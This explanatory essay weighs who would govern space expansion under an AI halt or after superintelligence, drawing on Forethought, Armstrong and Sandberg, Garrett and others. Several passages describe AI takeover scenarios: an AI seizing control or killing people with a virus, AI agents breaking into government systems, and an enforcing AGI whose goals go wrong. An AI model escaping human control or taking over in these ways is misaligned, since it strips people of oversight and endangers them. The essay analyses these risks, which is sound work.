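A long halt would probably begin with a disaster. In 2026, AI agents broke into company and government systems, which led to delays of a few weeks and a US-China incident channel. An AI-driven attack that left several large countries without electricity for a month might lead to a treaty. Rodriguez notes that two thirds of Americans already think AI is moving too fast, so politicians who proposed a halt would have many supporters from the start.

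To lead to a halt, an AI disaster would have to frighten both the American and Chinese governments, and they would have to blame AI in general instead of each other, which is far from certain. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the United States responded by developing a much more powerful one. After an AI attack, a frightened government might likewise decide that it needed better AI for defence.

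A halt would become easier to maintain in some ways after ten or twenty years. Companies would have built their businesses around approved models, and many would lose money if new ones appeared. Engineers who knew how to train frontier models would retire. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled existing chips and chip factories, a country that wanted to restart might need a decade or more to rebuild them, giving others plenty of time to intervene. Their own draft agreement leaves the chips in place as a compromise.

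They also intend the halt to be temporary. Governments would lift it once researchers had succeeded for several years at making AI share human goals and other safeguards were in place. If that took forty years, superintelligence might arrive in the 2070s, decades before large-scale space settlement on the more plausible schedule. The halt would last until 2110 only if the safety problem proved very hard or people held a lasting moral objection, like the one to human cloning.

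Governments have perhaps a 15 per cent chance of imposing a worldwide halt to AI development before superintelligence exists. Given the record of arms treaties, such a halt might have a 30 per cent chance of lasting until 2055 and a 10 per cent chance of lasting until 2110. Multiplying these chances gives about a 4.5 per cent chance that a deliberate halt holds off superintelligence until 2055, and a 1.5 per cent chance that it does so until 2110.

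### Whether a world with a ban would settle space

A settlement of a million people on Mars would be very hard to inspect. The MIRI draft suggests inspectors should be able to reach any large group of AI chips within 12 hours of an international airport. If someone on Mars broke the rules just after a launch window closed, inspectors from Earth could take 32 months to arrive, with 26 months spent waiting for the next window and six in flight.

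A ban that works because a single Dutch company makes all the crucial chipmaking machines would also be much weaker if a self-sufficient Martian city could make them. Governments might therefore forbid advanced chip factories off Earth, and settlers would still have to import any advanced chips they needed.

A settlement could get around this by using older chips, because the draft's controls apply only to chips made with 28-nanometre technology or finer, which factories first produced in quantity around 2011. Older chips can run pumps, power stations and radios, and the main computer on the Perseverance rover is far older in design. The settlement could be self-sufficient at roughly the technical level of 2010, but it would need many human workers to do much of what AI would do elsewhere. If the settlers wanted modern robots, they would have to import the chips or accept permanent inspectors.

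The draft would allow exceptions for safe, specialised AI such as self-driving vehicles, and governments could extend these to the construction robots that settlers need. But inspectors could not visit a million satellites, so SpaceX would probably lose the orbital data centres that it hopes will pay for its rockets.

How a halt would affect government spending on space is harder to guess. The United States went to the Moon to beat the Soviet Union, and a halt to AI would require the United States to cooperate with its current main rival. Two governments that trusted each other enough to share inspectors might build a lunar base together, or they might no longer have a reason to pay for one. People who had just lived through an AI disaster might want a refuge beyond Earth, but they might also distrust any large new technology.

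If governments enforcing an AI ban decided to settle space, they would have good reason to prefer spinning habitats near the Moon, because inspectors could reach them in a few days at any time of year.

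## Who would run the expansion if superintelligence came first

Superintelligence would probably let people settle space much sooner than they could without it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the Oxford research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could fit a century of technological progress into less than ten years. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, while AI research effort could grow about 25-fold a year, because running a model of a given ability gets roughly ten times cheaper each year and companies keep adding chips. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research would grow at close to AI's rate.

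At ten times the present pace, the 84 years until the more plausible date for large-scale settlement would shrink to a little over eight. Some parts of the work would be harder to speed up. Eight years include only about four launch windows to Mars, although better engines would let ships leave at other times, and children would still take twenty years to grow up. But superintelligence would remove much of the delay. The argument's last premise is that humans would probably not run this faster expansion by default.

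### From Mercury to other galaxies

The best-known estimate of how fast expansion could go comes from *Eternity in six hours*, a 2013 paper by Armstrong and Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They calculated what it would take to send self-replicating probes to every reachable galaxy, to show how strange it is that no aliens have arrived here. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature and automate any task that anyone can do.

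An acorn weighs about a gram and builds a tree that makes more acorns. "Eternity in Six Hours" uses this example in guessing that a probe's payload could weigh 30 grams, including an AI and small robotic arms for working on an asteroid. Its upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a cautious 1980 design by the engineer Robert Freitas that would take 500 years to copy itself.

The energy would come from a Dyson swarm, a vast number of mirrors that orbit the Sun and concentrate its light on generators. Machines would make the mirrors out of the planet Mercury, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface. A third of the sunlight would become usable power, and a tenth of that power would be used to throw rock into space, which would take about 9 megajoules per kilogram. Half the rock would be suitable for mirrors, and turning it into working mirrors would take five years.

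Sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers about 9 kilowatts per square metre. In five years, the first square kilometre of panels could lift about 5 million tonnes of rock, enough to make about 670 square kilometres of mirror, which would power the removal of far more rock. Six 670-fold increases in area would be enough to surround the Sun. In the paper's simulation, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, with most of the material removed in the last four.

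Electromagnetic launchers would then fire the probes, which carry rockets only for slowing down at the other end. The launch takes:

time = (number of probes × energy per probe) / (launcher efficiency × power of the swarm)

In the fusion case there are 1.52 billion probes, two for each galaxy, and each needs 9 × 10²⁰ joules. The launchers are 50 per cent efficient and the swarm supplies about 1.3 × 10²⁶ watts, so launching all the probes takes about 21,600 seconds, the six hours in the title.

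| Rocket for slowing down | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30-gram payload | Launch time, 500-tonne payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The journeys take much longer than the launch. A fusion probe would need about three million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy.

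Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and dust the weakest. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain weighing about a trillionth of a kilogram could destroy a probe. The number of probes they need to launch for one to arrive is:

R = e^(dAρ)

Here d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the density of dangerous grains. They get about 31 probes per galaxy and round up to 40. If space held ten times as many grains, R would be about 31 to the tenth power, or more than 700 trillion probes per galaxy. With a 500-tonne payload, the six hours would become 11,400 years.

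Settling the solar system depends on the first half of the plan, in which machines use sunlight and rock to build more machines, and not on the dust between galaxies. The paper does not show how soon anyone could build the first of these machines, and its forecast for AI and self-replication is only that they will arrive at some point in the next few millennia. If a superintelligence could design the machines in a few years, the 31-year disassembly of Mercury might begin this century.

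### Why machines suit space better than bodies do

Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a ship carrying several couples, a library and a factory would technically count as a self-replicating probe. But it would weigh thousands of tonnes and accelerate slowly, and the mission would have to survive any problems among the passengers.

Tolerance for acceleration alone would make machines much easier to launch than people. To bring people to half the speed of light at a comfortable 1 g, the acceleration of gravity on Earth, a launcher would have to be about 1.4 trillion kilometres long, more than 300 times Neptune's distance from the Sun. At 10,000 g, which the electronics in guided artillery shells survive for an instant, it would be about as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. That is still absurdly large, and the paper does not specify the launcher's design. Lasers could push probes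 without such a long launcher.

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) and in a 1992 essay, "Pigs in Cyberspace", that space would belong to machines as they became cleverer. He reasoned that human bodies evolved for Earth and do badly elsewhere, while simple machines had already travelled farther and seen more than any astronaut. The prospect did not trouble him, because he thought of intelligent robots as humanity's children. In *Robot* (1999) he imagined people living comfortably on Earth from taxes on robot-run companies, while the machines that left for space developed in their own way.

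Martin Rees, a former Astronomer Royal, gives people a larger role at the beginning. In *On the Future* (2018), he argues that every improvement in robots weakens the practical case for sending astronauts, and that governments should leave crewed flight to privately funded adventurers. Some of them might settle on Mars. The hostile environment would give them strong reasons to alter their bodies with genetic engineering and implants, and they would be far from regulators. Their descendants might eventually become electronic and no longer need air or a planet. Rees does not expect mass emigration, and he calls it a dangerous delusion to think space offers an escape from Earth's problems.

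Both are persuasive about exploration and mining, where nobody needs to be present. Their argument is weaker for settlement, since people who want to live on Mars gain little by sending a robot instead. It also covers only who travels and does the work, and humans could send machines everywhere while still making the decisions.

### AI expands under its own goals

According to Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), if AI took control from people or killed them, it would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of its own. This would happen only if humans lost the ability to correct the AI and the AI had a reason to spread.

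Armstrong and Sandberg list several reasons for expanding into space that could apply to almost any civilisation. Some of its members may want to colonise, and others may want to escape. Rulers who fear escapes might send probes everywhere first to police them. Spreading out also protects against disasters and keeps resources away from rivals. A civilisation stays at home only if every group able to leave chooses not to or is stopped. A single AI with no rivals or factions would lack some of these motives, but it would still have reason to spread out as protection against disasters.

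The astronomer Sergei Popov argued in 2026 that humans go into space largely for prestige, which a rational AI would not care about. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) agrees about the human motives but replies that what is rational depends on the goal. An AI that wanted to preserve knowledge, for instance, would have good reason to store copies of it around other stars. The reply is convincing because extra energy and spare copies help with nearly any goal, except one such as finishing a task on Earth and then stopping.

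Humans could survive this outcome and even live well, but they would not be running the expansion. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* describes an AI that cares about people to some degree and takes over without violence. The AI keeps everything outside the solar system but leaves people a flourishing, self-governing society on Earth. People might also travel on the AI's ships. As early as 1988, a writer named Albrecht suggested that humans might become passengers in the conquest of space.

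### Humans command and AI does the work

Good's machine under the United Nations was an early version of this outcome, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect something like it. Forethought adds a way people could bind even very powerful AI to rules they had written.

A world government could adopt a constitution for space, train an AGI to understand it, and give it the goal of enforcing the text. The government would put the AGI in charge of robot police and soldiers, and store copies of the AGI in several places so that no accident could destroy them all. As the working versions learned and changed, officials would reload the original to check that the others still interpreted the constitution in the same way. The essay compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, what the American constitution means. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty similarly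 if each could verify that the other's military AI was loyal to the treaty.

All of this assumes that engineers can give an AGI the goal they intend and can tell whether they have succeeded. If they cannot, the system meant to enforce the constitution would itself take over.

Humans would also have to keep up with the pace of events. Forethought imagines the history of the past century running ten times as fast while people think at their usual speed. In that scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Officials who oversaw a settlement programme at that pace would depend heavily on AI advice. They could still send a plan back, but they would lose ten days' worth of normal progress for every day they spent on it, and their rivals might not wait.

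If humans keep control of AI, they might also decide to stay on Earth. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, a forum post, points out that friendly AI may answer to companies, armies or police forces. Settling space might not be part of these organizations' job, or the people who run them might not want to do it.

The same technology could also allow one generation to rule all later ones. If an AGI enforced a constitution for ever, humans would be in charge when they signed it but might not be a century later, because nobody alive could change it. Forethought therefore suggests that major laws should expire unless people renew them, an idea Thomas Jefferson proposed when he wrote that every law naturally expires after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite network, also began with temporary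 agreements. Its members started renegotiating them after five years, and permanent agreements came into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

### Humans delay expansion to deliberate

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, wants humanity to think before it expands. He and Toby Ord have called for a "long reflection", a period in which people are safe from extinction and work out what they want before doing anything irreversible.

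Forethought gives two reasons to delay the expansion. First, the Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company with a brief technological lead could permanently outgrow everyone else without fighting a war. Second, nearly all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, and the first division of them might last a very long time.

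Governments could ban ownership of some space resources, or require several countries to approve each claim. Few governments want such limits today, so the limits could start later, for example once an intelligence explosion has begun or the space economy has reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. A new treaty might also forbid travel beyond the solar system without international agreement, except for science. Governments that expect nobody to make such a trip for centuries would have little reason to object.

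Humanity would lose very little by waiting. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimates that the expansion of the universe puts about one part in five billion of it out of reach each year. At that rate, a century of deliberation would lose about 83 of the 4.13 billion galaxies that the fastest probes could reach. 80,000 Hours cites Bostrom's argument that, because galaxies last billions of years, making expansion into space go well matters far more than starting a few decades sooner.

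A delay would work only if everyone who could launch probes kept to it. A group that left at close to light speed might get too far ahead to catch. But building launchers and power stations is much harder to hide than training an AI, and governments could use AI to watch for it. A delay after superintelligence might therefore be easier to enforce than the halts to AI development that governments have discussed so far.

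A ban on seizing asteroids might also fail to prevent one country from dominating. In the discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a forum post about space resources, one commenter guesses that there is so much room for growth on Earth that somebody could gain a decisive advantage without leaving it. If that is right, a country could become dominant despite the ban and later lift it.

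### No expansion because civilisation ends

Radio astronomers have listened for other civilisations for more than sixty years and heard nothing. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (*Acta Astronautica*), suggests that the reason could be AI acting as a "great filter", a barrier that stops almost all forms of life from spreading through the galaxy.

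Garrett, of the University of Manchester, argues that AI can advance faster than spaceflight. AI depends mostly on computing and information, so it can improve quickly and even help improve itself, while spaceflight is constrained by energy, materials and the frailty of bodies. Superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, but a self-sustaining civilisation on several planets may take many decades or centuries. If every technical civilisation develops AI first, each faces its dangers while still living on one planet.

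He describes two such dangers. Rival groups might put AI in charge of weapons, and its fast decisions could escalate a conflict into nuclear war. Or a superintelligence might regard its makers as a waste of energy and space and kill them, perhaps with an engineered virus.

To estimate how long civilisations last, he uses the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which stars form by the chances of each later step:

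N = R\* · fp · ne · fl · fi · ft · L

In the Drake equation, N is the number of civilisations in the galaxy that are sending out radio signals, and L is how long each one lasts. The first three factors cover stars and suitable planets and multiply to about 0.1. The next three cover life, intelligence and technology, and optimistic astronomers put their product at about 0.1 too. N is then 0.01L. If civilisations last 100 to 200 years, the galaxy has only one or two at a time, and astronomers should expect silence. People have used radio since the 1890s, so on this estimate humanity would last until the 2090s at most.

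The silence fits many other explanations too. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) finds that civilisations could last from about 5,000 to 100,000 years without finding one another, even if every Earth-like planet eventually produced intelligent life. Garrett also notes that biologists prefer far lower values for the middle factors. If those came to one in a million, the chance of finding a civilisation in the galaxy at any moment would be only about one in ten, even if civilisations lasted a million years, so the silence would not be evidence about AI.

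A more serious difficulty is that AI might survive its makers. Garrett himself writes that a post-biological civilisation would be especially well suited to space. An AI that killed everyone with a virus could then spread through the galaxy, and the silence would be as puzzling as before. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* raises the related objection that it is hard to explain why a civilisation with both AI and automated industry would not send out even a few quiet probes. The filter works only if the disaster also destroys the AI, as a nuclear war might if it came early enough.

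The disaster would also have to happen to almost every civilisation. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago, so a single civilisation that survived long enough to launch them could have reached us. They think some civilisations would settle their own planetary systems before mastering dangerous technologies, or would get through the dangerous period in a few decades.

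Garrett's estimate of 100 to 200 years therefore deserves little weight. His comparison between AI and spaceflight is much stronger and doesn't depend on any claim about aliens. An AI-driven war on Earth could also stop expansion, whether or not anything similar has happened elsewhere.

### Whether an early start would matter

Garrett proposes regulating AI and settling other planets quickly. If one world fell to a hostile AI, he argues, people on others might survive and learn from the failure. People could also test advanced AI at distant outposts without putting everyone at risk.

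During a visit to SpaceX in 2012, Elon Musk reportedly told Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, that a colony on Mars would let people escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis answered that this would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow them and destroy humanity there too. Musk was speechless, and soon afterwards he invested in DeepMind. Gizmodo and Business Insider retell the story from a 2023 article in the *New York Times*.

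Both retellings rely on the *Times*, so they do not independently confirm its account. *Vanity Fair* had published a slightly different version in 2017, in which Musk offered Mars as a refuge from rogue AI and Hassabis replied that AI would follow people there. The accounts agree on what Hassabis argued, but not on whether Musk had already thought of it.

A town of 10,000 people on Mars would exist around 2045 on the fastest settlement schedule and around 2083 on the more plausible one, so superintelligence would have to arrive fairly late for the town to exist first. Such a town might make its own air, water and food but still import computer chips.

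If the superintelligence on Earth were hostile, distance would give the town little protection. A radio signal could bring malicious software or a persuasive message within minutes. The residents could switch off their receivers and turn ships away, but they would then have to rely on their existing chips until those failed. A machine sent from Earth could reach them in about six months, or sooner with better engines.

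Independence would be difficult even if AI remained under human control. Forethought considers an economy that doubles every six months, which would grow about a millionfold in ten years. A town growing by 17 per cent a year would grow almost fivefold in that time, so it would become about 200,000 times smaller relative to Earth.

A small place can still be independent if its powerful neighbours respect its rights. Tuvalu, a Pacific country with about 10,000 people, belongs to the United Nations even though it could not defend itself against a large navy. A Martian town would first need a similar legal status. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory in space and makes each government responsible for what its companies do there, so the town's residents could not found a recognised state without new law.

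Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggests that first arrivals might also hold whole star systems indefinitely, because these may be much easier to defend than to attack. This is plausible across several light years, where defenders could have years of warning and the energy of a whole star, but a town that shares a solar system with a superintelligence has neither advantage.

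An early start would therefore help most if humans, or an AI that respects them, already held power on Earth. Mars residents could then vote, own land and argue that they should govern the planet, which would put them in a much better position than people who had only planned to go. If a hostile AI were in charge, a town of 10,000 would probably make no difference.

### Whether rules made now would last

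People could also try to influence the expansion by agreeing on rules before it begins, but 80,000 Hours acknowledges that powerful AI might erase the effect of those rules.

Suppose self-sustaining settlements are 80 years away and superintelligence is 60 years away. If the AI is hostile, all the preparation for settlement is lost. If it is on people's side, it could redo that work in about five years. Either way, a lawyer who spent a career on Martian property rights would have achieved little, whereas a doctor who saved someone's life during that time would have given that person several more decades.

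Fin Moorhouse, who wrote the 80,000 Hours guide, accepts most of this. He is less enthusiastic about long-term rules for space than about work on AI, and he agrees that space will probably matter enormously this century only if AI makes rapid settlement possible. But he thinks anyone sure that AI will sweep aside space rules should be equally sure that it will sweep aside every other attempt to improve governments or people's values. He is less pessimistic than that, and thinks there is some chance that a firm decision not to rush into space, made before AI arrived, would affect what happened next.

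One reply to Moorhouse is that better government does some good immediately, even if AI later makes it irrelevant, while rules for Martian cities have no effect until those cities exist. Moorhouse is right, though, that a friendly superintelligence would not solve every problem. It could work out how to divide an asteroid fairly, but if its owners had built it to serve only themselves, it could not make them want a fair division.

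Forethought argues that agreements to share power may be possible only before the intelligence explosion. A country has much more reason to promise the losers a share when it does not know whether it will win than after it has won. 80,000 Hours adds that governments care little about the very distant future, so they may be unusually willing to compromise over other star systems. If two powers later asked an AGI to enforce their treaties permanently, the rules in force at that moment might last.

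The details of early rules would probably not survive. A building code for Martian tunnels would be obsolete as soon as AI designed a better tunnel. A short, general rule, such as a requirement for international consent before anyone leaves the solar system, would have a better chance of lasting because it would still make sense after the technology changed.

### Authority and presence

Whether people run a settlement is a separate question from whether they live in it. For example, a parliament on Earth that could stop or redirect robot mines on Mercury would have authority over them, even if no human had ever been there.

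Delegating decisions to AI does not by itself take authority away from humans, and some delegation is unavoidable. *From Territorial Scale to Distributed Agency*, a forum post, notes that even the short signal delay to the Moon forces operators to leave split-second decisions to AI on site.

Elections would not always show who was in charge. Forethought points out that a future ruler might be able to design the preferences of new minds, and eventually those of human children. These citizens would sincerely support the government, so it would not need secret police to keep them loyal. A better test would be for a town to reject one of the AI's major plans every few years and ask for a different one. If the residents got the plan they asked for and nobody lost air or power, they would have good evidence that they were still in control.

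Distance also limits authority. A message takes about eight hours to travel to Neptune and back, which is fast enough for a government. The round trip takes eight and a half years for the nearest star and about five million years for Andromeda. 80,000 Hours suggests requiring uncrewed spacecraft to be able to respond to messages from Earth after launch. That requirement could keep the solar system under human authority, but a probe in another galaxy would in practice follow the instructions it had at launch.

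| Outcome | What it requires | Who has authority | Where humans live |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI expands under its own goals | Humans lose control, and the AI has a reason to spread | AI | Perhaps on Earth or as passengers, perhaps nowhere |
| Humans command and AI does the work | Humans keep control, keep up and want to expand | Humans | Wherever they choose |
| Humans delay expansion | Everyone able to launch keeps to the agreement | Humans, if they keep control while they wait | On Earth and in any existing outposts |
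| Civilisation ends | A disaster destroys AI as well as people | Nobody | Nowhere, or among the ruins |

At a reasonable guess, people have about a 60 per cent chance of keeping control of the first superintelligence. If they do, they have perhaps a 60 per cent chance of continuing to make the important decisions, instead of approving whatever AI proposes or binding their descendants to permanent rules. That gives humans about a 36 per cent chance of having real authority over any expansion that followed. Both estimates are rough, and the first depends on whether researchers can learn to verify an AI's goals before it is too capable to correct.
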